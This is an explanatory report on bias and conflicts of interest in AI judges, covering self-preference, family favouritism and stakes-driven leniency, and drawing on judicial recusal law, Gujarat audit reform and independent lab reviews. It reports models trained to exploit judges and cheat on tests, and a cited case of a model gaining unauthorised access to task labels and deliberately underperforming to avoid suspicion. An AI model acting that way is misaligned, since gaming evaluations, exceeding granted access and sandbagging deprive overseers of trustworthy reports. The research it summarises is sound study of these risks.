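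The researchers checked the method on models whose habits they already knew. It correctly identified whether a model had learnt to please users, graders or the company's leadership in a set of short programming tasks. It also gave a gap of 86 points, instead of 33, for a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had trained to cheat on tests.

In this study, training increased the evaluated system's tendency to work towards a favourable verdict, which makes it more likely to find whatever weakness a judge has, but no judge gave a corrupt verdict. The figures come from unfinished versions of one model, mostly on programming tasks, and safety training might have reduced them. Individual observations, though not measurements, suggest similar behaviour in newer frontier models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's description of a Claude Mythos model that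 gained unauthorised access to the correct labels for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because it reasoned that a perfect score would look suspicious.

### Leniency towards other AI systems

Gupta and colleagues made AI judges more lenient, without any training, by adding one sentence about the evaluated model's fate. They tested three judges, Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, on 1,520 answers from two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and WildGuard, and from MT-Bench, a set of general questions. The answers were good, subtly harmful, openly harmful or plain refusals. Each judge labelled every answer four times, once without the extra sentence and once with each of its three versions (retraining, shutdown and release), for a total of 18,240 judgments.

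The judges had the most room for discretion on the subtly harmful answers. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of these answers that each judge called unsafe when the prompt mentioned a consequence.

| Judge | HarmBench: retraining | HarmBench: shutdown | HarmBench: release | WildGuard: retraining | WildGuard: shutdown | WildGuard: release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | −6.0 | −5.3 | −4.0 | 0.0 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
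| DeepSeek-R1 32B | −7.1 | −2.3 | −9.8 | −1.5 | −6.5 | +2.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −6.0 | −5.3 | −7.3 | −2.7 | −3.3 | −4.0 |

The fall of 9.8 points, about 15 answers out of 150, is the largest on the two safety benchmarks. All nine changes on HarmBench are towards leniency. On WildGuard, only DeepSeek-V3 was consistently more lenient, while Qwen became slightly stricter or stayed the same. Across all four kinds of answer, the detailed results for both benchmarks contain 46 changes towards leniency, 16 towards strictness and 10 cases of no change, which is slightly less one-sided than the paper's own summary.

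On HarmBench, all three judges became more lenient when told that millions of people would use the model after its release. Gupta and colleagues had expected them to become stricter, as a careful judge should, because a missed danger would then do more harm. On MT-Bench, the promise of release lowered the share of flawed answers that DeepSeek-V3 called unsafe from 73.8% to 61.3%. They suggest that training on human approval may have made the judges avoid conflict whenever an evaluation seems important, whatever the consequences.

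The experiment can't separate the effect of the consequences from the effect of being told that the evaluation matters, because the prompt without consequences contained no extra text. A control prompt with an irrelevant sentence of similar length would have helped. The DeepSeek-R1 judge, which showed the largest drop, also ran at a setting that makes its output partly random. Its three results for each kind of answer share one baseline run, so an unusually strict baseline would make it look lenient in all three. This is less of a concern for the other two judges, which ran at temperature 0.

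Leniency didn't always make the verdicts worse. Qwen wrongly called 10% of the good HarmBench answers unsafe when the prompt mentioned no consequences, and 7.3% in each of the other versions. But the same leniency lets more subtly harmful answers through. A keyword search of the DeepSeek-R1 judge's reasoning traces found no sign of any of this.

### Exploitation, sympathy or a bargain?

The evidence is strongest for learned exploitation. It appeared with several families of judges, on both arithmetic and open-ended requests, and in Wang's study the judge's acceptance can be compared with the correct answers. The models in training had at most 8 billion parameters, but a small model's answers still misled GPT-4.1, which was recently a leading commercial model. Larger models are more capable, so they might make more real progress under the same judge, but they might also find its weaknesses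 sooner. The o3 checkpoints give some reason to expect the second outcome, though that work did not measure how often a judge was wrong.

Sympathy is a weaker explanation for the judges' leniency in the stakes experiment by Gupta and colleagues. If the judges had been trying to spare the model harm, the threat of shutdown should have influenced them more than the threat of retraining, but it influenced all three less when they graded subtly harmful answers on HarmBench. A better test would vary who faces the consequences. If judges were as lenient when the prompt said a person's job was at stake as when it said another model faced shutdown, concern for fellow AI systems would be a poor explanation. Self-preference is separate, since a judge can favour its own model's work without knowing anything about consequences.

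A bargain would require the judge to gain something from a favourable verdict and to change the verdict for that reason. The judges in the training experiments had nothing to gain, because their parameters stayed the same whatever they decided, and the messages in the stakes experiment mentioned benefits and penalties only for the evaluated model. The closest thing to an inducement is the broken promise in Højmark and colleagues' study, where a belief about rewards changed the model's behaviour by 78 points, but that model was doing a task rather than judging one. An experimenter could test whether the same sensitivity would make the model a corruptible judge by training one copy to believe that lenient verdicts earn rewards and another to believe that accurate verdicts do, then having both grade work of known quality.

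## Can an AI judge be disqualified for a conflict of interest?

A model can favour its own answers without any threat or reward, so making bribes more expensive doesn't prevent this bias. Courts deal with conflicts like this by removing the judge before the hearing. The principle that nobody may judge their own case goes back at least to Roman law. In 1610, English judges applied it to a college of physicians that was both party and judge when it punished unlicensed doctors.

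Whoever runs an evaluation can easily replace an AI judge with another model. The harder parts are identifying which models have a conflict of interest and having enough models left after excluding them.

### When a human judge must step aside

Section 455 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code requires federal judges to withdraw from any case in which their impartiality "might reasonably be questioned". It also lists specific conflicts. Judges must not hear a case that they worked on as lawyers, or one in which they have a financial interest in a party, "however small". They must also withdraw if a relative within the third degree is a party or a lawyer in the case. The degree is the number of steps through the family tree, so uncles and nieces count but cousins do not. Judges must keep track of their own finances, and the parties cannot waive a conflict on the list.

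The US Constitution sets a lower minimum. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), a village mayor tried people for possessing alcohol and received extra pay from the fines only if he convicted them. The Supreme Court accepted that some mayors would not let $12 a case affect their judgment, but it disqualified him because the arrangement would tempt an average person.

The best-known modern case, *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co* (2009), involved an elected judge. A West Virginia jury had ordered the coal company Massey to pay $50 million to Hugh Caperton and his mining companies. Before the appeal, Massey's chairman, Don Blankenship, spent about $3 million to help a lawyer, Brent Benjamin, win a seat on the state's highest court. Blankenship spent more than all of Benjamin's other supporters combined. Benjamin won with 53% of the vote, refused three times to withdraw from the case, and twice joined a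 3–2 majority that overturned the verdict.

The US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that Benjamin should have withdrawn. It considered how an average judge would be likely to behave in his position, given the size of Blankenship's spending compared with the rest of the campaign and how soon the appeal followed. It did not decide whether Benjamin was biased or question his belief that he wasn't. The majority compared the situation to one in which "a man chooses the judge in his own cause". Chief Justice Roberts objected that a "probability of bias" was too vague a test for courts to apply. Justice Scalia added that the ruling would give lawyers another tactic for getting rid of judges they disliked.

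### Judges who rule on their own bias

Benjamin himself decided each of Caperton's requests that he withdraw, as judges commonly do. In 2004, Scalia went duck hunting with Vice President Dick Cheney while a case involving Cheney was before the Supreme Court. *Duck Hunting, Deliberating, and Disqualification*, a law journal article critical of the federal statute, opens with Scalia's reason for staying on the case, which was that withdrawing would not be proper since "I do not believe my impartiality can reasonably be questioned".

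Around 2016, judges on the highest court in about 35 US states decided requests for their own disqualification, and only the US Supreme Court could review their decisions, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The institute proposes that a different judge decide these requests in writing, and that an appeal court consider the question afresh instead of deferring to the judge concerned. It would also let litigants reject one trial judge without giving a reason.

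Asking an AI judge whether it can be fair would have the same weakness. A developer deciding whether its model is fit to judge its own product also has a commercial interest in the answer.

### The case against strict disqualification

Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, calls the rule against judging one's own case a misleading half-truth. He argues that impartiality is valuable but has drawbacks, and that lawmakers often have good reason to accept a conflict of interest. At local tennis tournaments, players in the early rounds decide for themselves whether a ball was in or out, because referees for every match would be too expensive. When a second judge takes over a request for recusal, that judge has to spend time learning the background of the case, and the first judge's knowledge of it is lost.

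People who know enough to judge a matter are often biased about it. Specialist regulators, for example, may have close ties to the industry they regulate because few other people understand it. The Supreme Court allowed a state medical board both to investigate doctors and to decide their cases, partly because a ban on combining these roles would have disrupted too many procedures that worked well. Independence can also conflict with impartiality. Members of Congress appear to violate the rule against judging one's own case when they vote on their own pay, but a president who set their pay could use it to control them.

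Sometimes every available judge has a conflict. When federal judges sue over cuts to judicial salaries, every federal judge has a financial interest in the result. Under the "rule of necessity", judges may hear a case despite a conflict if all of them would otherwise be disqualified. Vermeule doubts that it is always necessary for conflicted judges to do so, since a court could decline to hear the case.

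He recommends weighing the benefits of an extra precaution against its drawbacks, and looking for other ways to limit the harm from a conflict of interest. For example, Congress can expel its own members, but only by a two-thirds vote, which makes it harder for a majority to remove its opponents. For AI judges, the most relevant drawbacks of disqualification are the loss of expertise and the possible lack of a suitable replacement. The most capable judge may come from the same developer as the system it evaluates, and only a few developers make models of that standard. Whether to exclude it therefore depends partly on how biased it is.

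### How much do models favour their own answers?

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, measured this for eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese Qwen family. Each model answered 620 questions that American doctors had asked at work, then ranked all eight answers to each question from best to worst. The judges saw the answers in random order and without names, and were told not to guess who wrote them. Including further tests on simulated consultations, the study covers 13,760 judgments.

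To separate self-preference from quality, the researchers kept the answer fixed and changed the judge. Their main measure, Answer Rank Bias, is

D = (r₁ + r₂ + … + r₇) / 7 − r₀,

where r₀ is the rank that an answer gets from the model that wrote it, and r₁ to r₇ are the ranks that the same answer gets from the other seven judges. A lower number is a better rank. If the others put an answer fourth on average and its own model puts it second, D is 4 − 2 = 2. A positive value means that the model ranks its answer higher than the others do.

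All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 positions out of a possible seven. The ranks in the table's second and third columns follow from D and from how often each judge placed its own answer above a competitor.

| Model | Rank from its own judge | Average rank from the other seven | Answer Rank Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
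| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

The larger Qwen model ranked its own answers above only 30% of its competitors', so a count of wins would have suggested little favouritism, but it still ranked its answers higher than the other judges did. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of its competitors', but the other judges also ranked its answers best. Its bias of 0.97 is nearly the highest it could have been, since an answer that others already rank second can rise by only one place. The measure can therefore understate favouritism in models that write very good answers.

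Scores are harder to compare than ranks because some judges are stricter than others. On a scale from 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 94% of the competition.

Competitors account for some of the 1.22 positions, because a judge that moves its own answer up moves others down, which lowers the average rank those answers get from outsiders. With eight judges, this effect makes up one eighth of the average, so a typical judge promotes its own answer by about 1.07 positions. In the simulated consultations, where the models questioned and advised a patient played by another model, the average Answer Rank Bias was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62.

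The study has no ground truth because doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so a model may sometimes be right to rank its own answer higher than the others did. But all eight models are unlikely to have been better judges of their own work than of everyone else's, especially when they disagreed about the same answers. OpenAI's two models had the largest bias, and according to Ansari and colleagues, OpenAI's models are also the most common judges in medical benchmarks.

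### Why hiding the author's name does not help

Teachers often mark exams without seeing students' names so that they cannot favour anyone they know. To see whether names affected AI judges, the researchers repeated the test on 200 questions and told the judges which model had written each answer. The average bias fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 positions, whereas it should have risen if the judges favoured particular names. Hiding the names therefore did not reduce the bias.

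The preference seems to come from the text itself. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) recorded the probability that judges from four model families gave to each token (a word or part of a word) in the answers they compared. Judges gave a typical token a probability of about 50% in answers from their own family and about 25% in answers from other families.

When the researchers controlled for this familiarity, the estimated favouritism towards models from the judge's own family shrank by 61%. They do not conclude that familiarity causes the bias. The judge and its relatives may have learnt the same standard for a good answer in training, which would make the relatives' answers both predictable to the judge and good by its standard.

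Another model could rewrite every answer in the same style, which would blind judges more thoroughly. But the rewriting model would belong to a family too, and it might remove details that deserved credit. Judges might still recognise familiar arguments or choices of evidence.

Stricter marking criteria don't solve the problem either. The judges in the medical study had five criteria, including accuracy and completeness. On 100 of the questions, the average bias without these criteria was 1.26. Ansari and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Pombal, Rei and Martins, which found that self-preference persisted when judges answered a series of yes-or-no questions designed to be objective.

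### Families and descendants

If familiar text is the problem, stopping a model from judging itself is not enough. Awuni and colleagues tested models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi families, all released in 2024, and never gave a judge its own answers. The judges compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts, with each pair shown in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments.

A judge may prefer its own family's answers because they are better, so the preference alone doesn't show favouritism. Across the four families in the study, this preference followed the quality of the answers almost exactly. Qwen, which wrote the best answers, had an advantage of 16 percentage points with its own judge, while Yi, which wrote the worst, had an advantage slightly below zero.

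The researchers therefore compared the support each family got from its own judge with the support it got from the other three. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and 54.4% from the others. For Yi, the figures were 49.7% and 42.1%, so both families had an advantage of 7.6 points. Gemma's advantage was 8.4 points and Llama's was 3.4. The effect did not shrink when the researchers accounted for which answer human readers had preferred.

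Adding a judge related to one candidate to the panel changed 18.5% of the results compared with a balanced panel. Not all of those changes reflect favouritism, because several of these older judges also had a strong position bias. The Gemma judge named a different winner 79% of the time when the two answers swapped positions.

The medical study found similar evidence for newer models. Judges ranked answers from their own family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. Half of those verdicts were on the judge's own answers, so the researchers draw no conclusion about sister models. But if the judges had not favored sister models, the average should have been only about 0.6.

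Only some AI judges favour models from their own family. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) compared the scores from nine AI judges with those from trained human raters on 5,364 answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave their own answers higher scores than the human ratings justified, and judges from both families also favoured other models in their family. Llama and Mistral judges showed no family preference. Llama 3 8B gave its own answers lower scores than the human ratings justified, particularly for faithfulness (not adding unrelated information).

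Dussert (2026), in *Who judges the judges?*, found no self-preference in four small models that scored answers to 48 prompts. Phi4-mini showed the strongest effect in the opposite direction, giving its own answers 0.895 on average and the other models' answers 0.940. This comparison mixes bias with quality, and phi4-mini did write the lowest-scoring answers of the four. But quality explains only about half of the gap, because the other three judges gave phi4-mini's answers about 0.92. With so few prompts and models, the result is weak evidence about judges in general, but together with the Llama result it shows that a shared origin does not always produce favouritism.

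Models from different developers can also be related. Companies often use a strong model to write training examples for a weaker one, which learns to write in a similar way. If the strong model then judges the weaker one, it may favor writing that resembles its own, a bias researchers call preference leakage. Neither Ansari and colleagues nor Awuni and colleagues tested for it, so there is less evidence for excluding such judges than for excluding sister models. In a related case, the nonsense refusals in Liu and colleagues' experiment fooled both gpt-oss-120b and the judge trained on its output.

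### A recusal rule for eight judges

These findings suggest a rule with three levels of strictness. A benchmark could exclude only the evaluated model from judging. A stricter benchmark could also exclude every model in its family, and the strictest could add any model that learnt from its outputs or supplied its training examples. The table applies the rule to the eight judges in the medical study. The strictest level uses an invented example in which both Qwen models learnt from GPT-5.6 Sol's answers.

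| Judges excluded | Judges left to evaluate GPT-5.6 Sol | Judges left to compare Sol with Claude Opus 5 | Judges left to rank all eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| The same model | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| The same family | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Models linked by training data | 4 | 2 | 0 |

When Sol is the only model under evaluation, even the strictest rule leaves four judges, two from Anthropic and two from Google. When Sol competes with Claude Opus 5, the same rule leaves only Google's two Gemini models. These may count for little more than one vote, since related models tend to make similar mistakes.

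When a benchmark ranks all eight models, the rule of necessity comes into play because every judge is also a contestant. The benchmark can avoid this by comparing answers in pairs. When two answers come from different families, the four models in the other two families can judge them, and the benchmark can then combine the results into one ranking. This works less well if training links disqualify one of the remaining families.

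The benefit of recusal depends on how many other judges there are. With all eight judges voting, Sol came fourth in the medical study, with an average rank of 4.30 against 4.39 for Claude Sonnet 5. If no model judges its own answers, Sol's average becomes 4.67 and Sonnet's 4.47, so Sonnet moves ahead. The other places stay the same. A benchmark that used Sol as its only judge would have a much bigger problem, because Sol gave its own answers an average rank of 1.7.

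### Who can certify a model's ancestry?

An AI judge's connections can be harder to trace than a human judge's relatives, who are usually a matter of record. A model's name normally identifies its developer, but developers often keep the sources of their training data secret. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that most AI judges favoured their own output less on summaries than on open questions. They suspected that the judges had seen the older summarisation datasets in training, but could not check without the training data.

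Disclosure by developers would help, though they have commercial reasons to leave things out. Someone would also have to decide how much shared data is too much. The internet now contains a lot of AI-written text, so a model may have learnt from a competitor's answers without its developer intending it. The law has exceptions for a similar problem with judges' shareholdings. For example, a judge who owns part of a mutual fund does not normally have to withdraw from cases about companies the fund invests in.

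The probabilities that a judge assigns to an answer give outsiders some evidence of a family connection between the judge and a competitor. If one competitor's text is unusually predictable to the judge, the two models may have learnt from the same material. This cannot prove a connection, since simple or conventional writing is predictable to any model. Many commercial services also do not provide these probabilities.

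It may be more practical to test AI judges directly for bias. The Supreme Court relied on Benjamin's position because no one could measure his bias. An AI judge's origins are often secret, but anyone can give it thousands of answers and compare its rankings with those of other judges. A judge that consistently favours one competitor is a poor choice for that competitor's case, whatever the reason. A developer could still tune a judge to do well on a known test, so the answers used for testing should be new.

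### Correcting the verdict instead of excluding the judge

Once someone has measured a judge's bias, they can try to subtract it. Spiliopoulou and colleagues model a judge's score as the sum of several parts. Leaving out the adjustments for the judge's general strictness and the type of criterion, it is

score = β × human score + γ + λ,

where β is how closely the judge follows human ratings, γ is the bonus for its own answers and λ is the bonus for those of its relatives. An answer gets at most one of the two bonuses. In the researchers' simulated example, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If two answers both have a human score of 0.5, the judge gives 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 to a stranger's and 0.65 to its own. Subtracting 0.25 makes them equal again.

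The real bonuses in the study were much smaller, but so were the differences between models. The self-preference it found was about 0.02, which was also about the gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so correcting for it could decide which of them came first.

To estimate the bonuses, the researchers needed independent scores, so they used three human ratings for every answer on every criterion. They got similar results using AI judges from other families as the reference, but anyone who has such judges could simply use them instead of the conflicted judge. The bonus also differed between tasks and criteria, so a correction estimated on one benchmark may be wrong on another. If the judge likes long answers more than people do, and its own answers happen to be long, the method will wrongly count that preference as self-preference. Awuni and colleagues also cite a 2026 paper by Yang and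 colleagues, which found that success in reducing bias depends on the judge, the prompt and the method.

Exclusion is therefore the better remedy when enough capable, unrelated judges are available. It needs no estimate of the bias, and outsiders can easily check that the operator followed the rule. Correction makes more sense when a related judge is much more accurate than the alternatives, or when every available judge has a conflict. In either case, the operator can publish the results with and without the related judge so readers can see whether that judge changed the outcome.

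Subtracting a judge's average bonus achieves nothing when the judge is used as a reward model. Training of the kind that Wang used rewards an answer only for scoring above its group's average. If a judge adds 0.25 to every answer in the group, the average also rises by 0.25 and the model learns the same thing as it would without the bonus. The bonus becomes a risk when the judge gives more of it to the answers it finds most familiar, because training then makes the model write more like the judge. Subtracting a fixed amount from every score doesn't remove that preference, whereas an unrelated judge would have no special preference for the first judge's style.

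## Who should choose and pay the judge?

A recusal rule removes judges with a conflict of interest, but someone still has to choose among those that remain. If the strictest rule leaves four judges for GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI may pick one, the company can try all four and keep the most generous. The best evidence on how to prevent this kind of capture comes from factories in western India.

### Auditors who work for the polluter

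In 1996, the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in waste water and boiler smoke, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. The factory chooses the auditor and pays the fee.

*Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an audit system with strict formal rules. Audit teams needed a new certificate every two years, no firm could audit a factory for more than three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certificates. But the regulator considered the reports unreliable and barely reviewed them. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, while an honest audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost around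 40,000. At that price, many auditors cannot have taken all the required measurements.

The researchers hired engineering colleges to measure the same pollutants at the same places. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported 93% of factories within the legal limit, including 73% between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Across all pollutants, about 85% of the auditors' readings showed compliance, compared with 56% of the colleges', which means that 29% of readings were falsely reported as compliant.

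### What the Gujarat reform changed

The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. With the regulator's agreement, the researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under new rules for 2009 and 2010. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these factories, and a central fund paid that auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees. The colleges rechecked a random 20% of the auditors' readings without notice, usually within a couple of weeks.

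In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers calculated

Δ = (auditor's reading − college's reading) / standard deviation of the colleges' readings,

and then averaged the results. If an auditor reported 140 where the college found 200, and the standard deviation was 120 (all invented figures), Δ would be −0.5. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

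The reform cut false compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to about 5%, but it did not end the problem. Auditors under the new rules still reported 39% of their particle readings as just below the limit, while the colleges found 14% in that range.

Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, including 15 of the 34 firms in the second year. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new rules, which changed who chose the firm, who paid it and who might check its work. Better auditors joining the new scheme can't explain this difference, because it compares each firm with itself.

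Factories in the reformed group responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the comparison group's. The improvement came mostly from the dirtiest factories, which faced the regulator's harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The estimate depends on a few very high readings in the comparison group. It falls to 0.11 if the top 1% of readings are capped, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the high readings were real.

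The researchers tested the reform only as a bundle, so nobody can say how much of the effect came from random assignment, central payment, back-checks or pay for accuracy. They argue that each would be weak alone. If nobody checked the readings, a factory could offset the effect of higher official pay with a secret payment. Back-checks would achieve less if factories still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would keep attracting clients. An auditor assigned at random but paid too little would still skip measurements.

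Pay for accuracy began a year later than the other changes, so there is some evidence of its separate effect. When it began, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group and the earlier trend. But every auditor in the reformed group got the new terms at the same time, so something else that changed that season could also explain the jump.

More checking alone may not be enough. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a policy report on the same project, found no significant fall in pollution in preliminary results when government inspections doubled from two to four a year. The report attributes this to the several steps that still separate an inspection from a penalty.

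### Appointment by the interested party

Olympic winter sports offer some evidence of what the method of appointment does without the other reforms. In both ski jumping and figure skating, judges give athletes from their own country higher marks than other judges do. The more biased judges were less likely to be selected for the Olympics in ski jumping, where a central body chose the judges, but more likely to be selected in figure skating, where national federations chose them.

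A skating federation wants its athletes to win, so it benefits from a judge who favours them. Judges who want to go to the Olympics can work this out without being told. Skating's later move to anonymous marks addressed a different problem, the pressure on judges whose marks are public. The comparison between the two sports is weaker evidence than the Indian experiment because their systems were not assigned at random and the sports differ in other ways. But the pattern is what one would expect if appointment by an interested party rewards bias.

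The company that sells a language model as a judge seeks repeat business, though the model itself does not. If laboratories chose judges by how well their own products scored, a supplier of lenient judges, much like the auditors in Gujarat, would win more business even if no laboratory asked for leniency.

### Choosing the model that decides a dispute

An experiment on customer complaints shows how much a company could gain by choosing the AI judge in its own case. Three people from Kleros, a platform that settles disputes using randomly selected members of the public, describe the experiment in the Wolters Kluwer article *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*. They gave AI judges 99 disputes between customers and Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. All the models received the same instructions and the decision rules that the human jurors had used.

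| AI judge | Customer wins | Company wins |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.5 | 3 | 96 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 14 | 85 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 94 |

A hypothetical company with 10,000 similar disputes a year would win about 1,100 more of them with ChatGPT 5.5 as the judge than with Claude Opus 4.7. It could gain this advantage just by naming the model in its terms of service, without bribing a judge or hiding evidence.

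Naming a model without its version would not settle the choice of judge for long. The two versions of Claude agreed on 88 of the 99 disputes. In the other 11, the ruling changed from favoring the customer to favoring the company ten times, and the other way once. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time.

In one case, a customer disputed a $60 charge on a card inactive since 2022, and Lemon had no evidence that the customer had authorised it. Opus 4.7 ruled for the customer. Opus 4.8 found Lemon's defence weak but ruled that the customer had not proved the claim.

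Neither version was obviously wrong, since the disagreement was about who had to prove what. Whoever writes the judge's instructions could settle that question in one sentence, so a company that must accept a neutral model could still gain an advantage by writing the prompt. The experiment also has no ground truth. The human jurors' record was closer to Opus 4.7's, but the jurors may have been too kind to customers.

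The article describes an experiment, and Lemon was not in a real dispute over which model to use. It suggests lists of approved models, disclosure of the exact version and a right to challenge the choice. It also recommends panels of models, which resemble the product that Kleros sells. Disclosure is the easiest of these to adopt, but a customer who learns the model's name gains little without knowing its record or being able to object. An approved list shifts the problem of choosing to whoever maintains it. The ski-jumping example suggests that a central body with no stake in the disputes should maintain the list, rather than companies that each nominate a favourite.

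### Choosing which results to publish

Developers who control which scores are published can distort a result even when the judges are honest. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, examined Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Some developers could test several versions of a model privately and withhold the scores they did not like. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

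Suppose all 27 versions are equally good, and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of σ. On average, the highest of the 27 scores will be about 2σ above the true level. If σ were 10 points (an invented figure), a developer that published only its best score would gain about 20 points from luck, even if every voter were honest and every published vote genuine.

Real versions differ in quality, so a developer has good reason to find out which one people prefer. It can do so fairly by choosing a version from the private results and then publishing a score from new votes. The new score doesn't benefit from the luck that helped the version get chosen, provided the developer must publish it whatever the result. The same rule would work for an AI judge, with new questions instead of new votes. New questions would not help if the developer had also picked the most favourable judge, because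 that judge's consistent preferences would affect the new score too.

### An outside reviewer on the company's terms

Laboratories also assess whether their own models are dangerous. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models is low. One section is titled "Claude's review of this risk assessment", so the company used its own model as one of the reviewers. It also turned to METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.

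*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's verdict in October. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities. They considered Anthropic's report far from adequate to rule out with confidence misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

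Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after the company's comments, none to its conclusions. This is good evidence that Anthropic tolerated criticism in this case, but weaker evidence that a veto is harmless, because the public cannot know how many reviews a company has blocked, and a reviewer who knows about the veto may soften a draft without being asked. The review was also fairly brief, and METR relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report instead of investigating for itself.

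Anthropic announced new terms five days before that review appeared, though they did not apply to it. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company promised METR staff access to information similar to that of its own employees. It also gave up its veto, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic can still demand redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legal advice and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

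METR published two more assessments in November, after seeing far more internal material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risks from the July models were low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR said so and listed what it could and could not discuss, so readers know how much is missing. They still have to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR itself found open to several interpretations.

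None of these terms changes who appoints the reviewer. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (September 2026), SE Gyges argued that METR is not independent enough for the job. METR accepts no money from AI companies for its reviews, but it accepts free use of their models and has acknowledged that some of its staff have close friends at those companies. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

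METR's public disagreements with Anthropic suggest that it doesn't simply approve whatever the company does. They don't rule out a milder bias, since the biased auditors in Moore and colleagues' experiments were presumably sincere too. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially. Those rules remove one kind of pressure, but an evaluator that could lose its access still has a reason to withhold criticism.

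### Why developers want to choose, and what could replace their choice

Developers have reasonable arguments for keeping control. One is confidentiality, which Anthropic gives as its reason for limiting what it publishes. Some safety information could help criminals, and details about computing power or training could help competitors. This is a good reason to limit publication, but it doesn't show that the company should choose the reviewer. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), the reviewers read the complete text and then publicly assessed the company's redactions. A reviewer appointed by someone else could do this under the same duty of secrecy.

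Confidentiality matters even less when an AI judge scores a finished product, because the judge needs only the questions and the product's answers, not the product's training data or parameters. A laboratory may still not want to send an unreleased product's answers to a competitor's model, but an independent body could avoid this by running a judge with publicly available parameters on its own computers.

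Cost is a weak objection to independent judging on benchmarks. Even at the highest price Lukassen and colleagues found among current language models, 10,000 comparisons would cost $73. Human reviewers cost much more, and an independent body would need enough money to pay them properly. In Gujarat, the fixed audit fee was nearly twice the average price factories had been paying. Laboratories could pay into a common fund according to their size, so that no payment depended on a particular result.

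The most serious objection is that outsiders may know too little. A developer knows how its model behaves and which tricks it has learnt, and a judge that works well on other models' answers may fail on that model's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a similar concern from Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI platform Hugging Face, who said that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Hugging Face is in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation work.

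Developers can contribute this knowledge without making the final choice. A laboratory could nominate several judges and describe their known weaknesses. An outside body could then test the judges on answers from the product for which the correct verdicts are known. It could choose the most accurate judge and fix its version and instructions before anyone sees the product's scores. This is harder for open-ended work, where the body would need human experts to supply the correct verdicts. The body would also have to keep the test questions secret, or the laboratory could nominate judges that it had tuned to pass.

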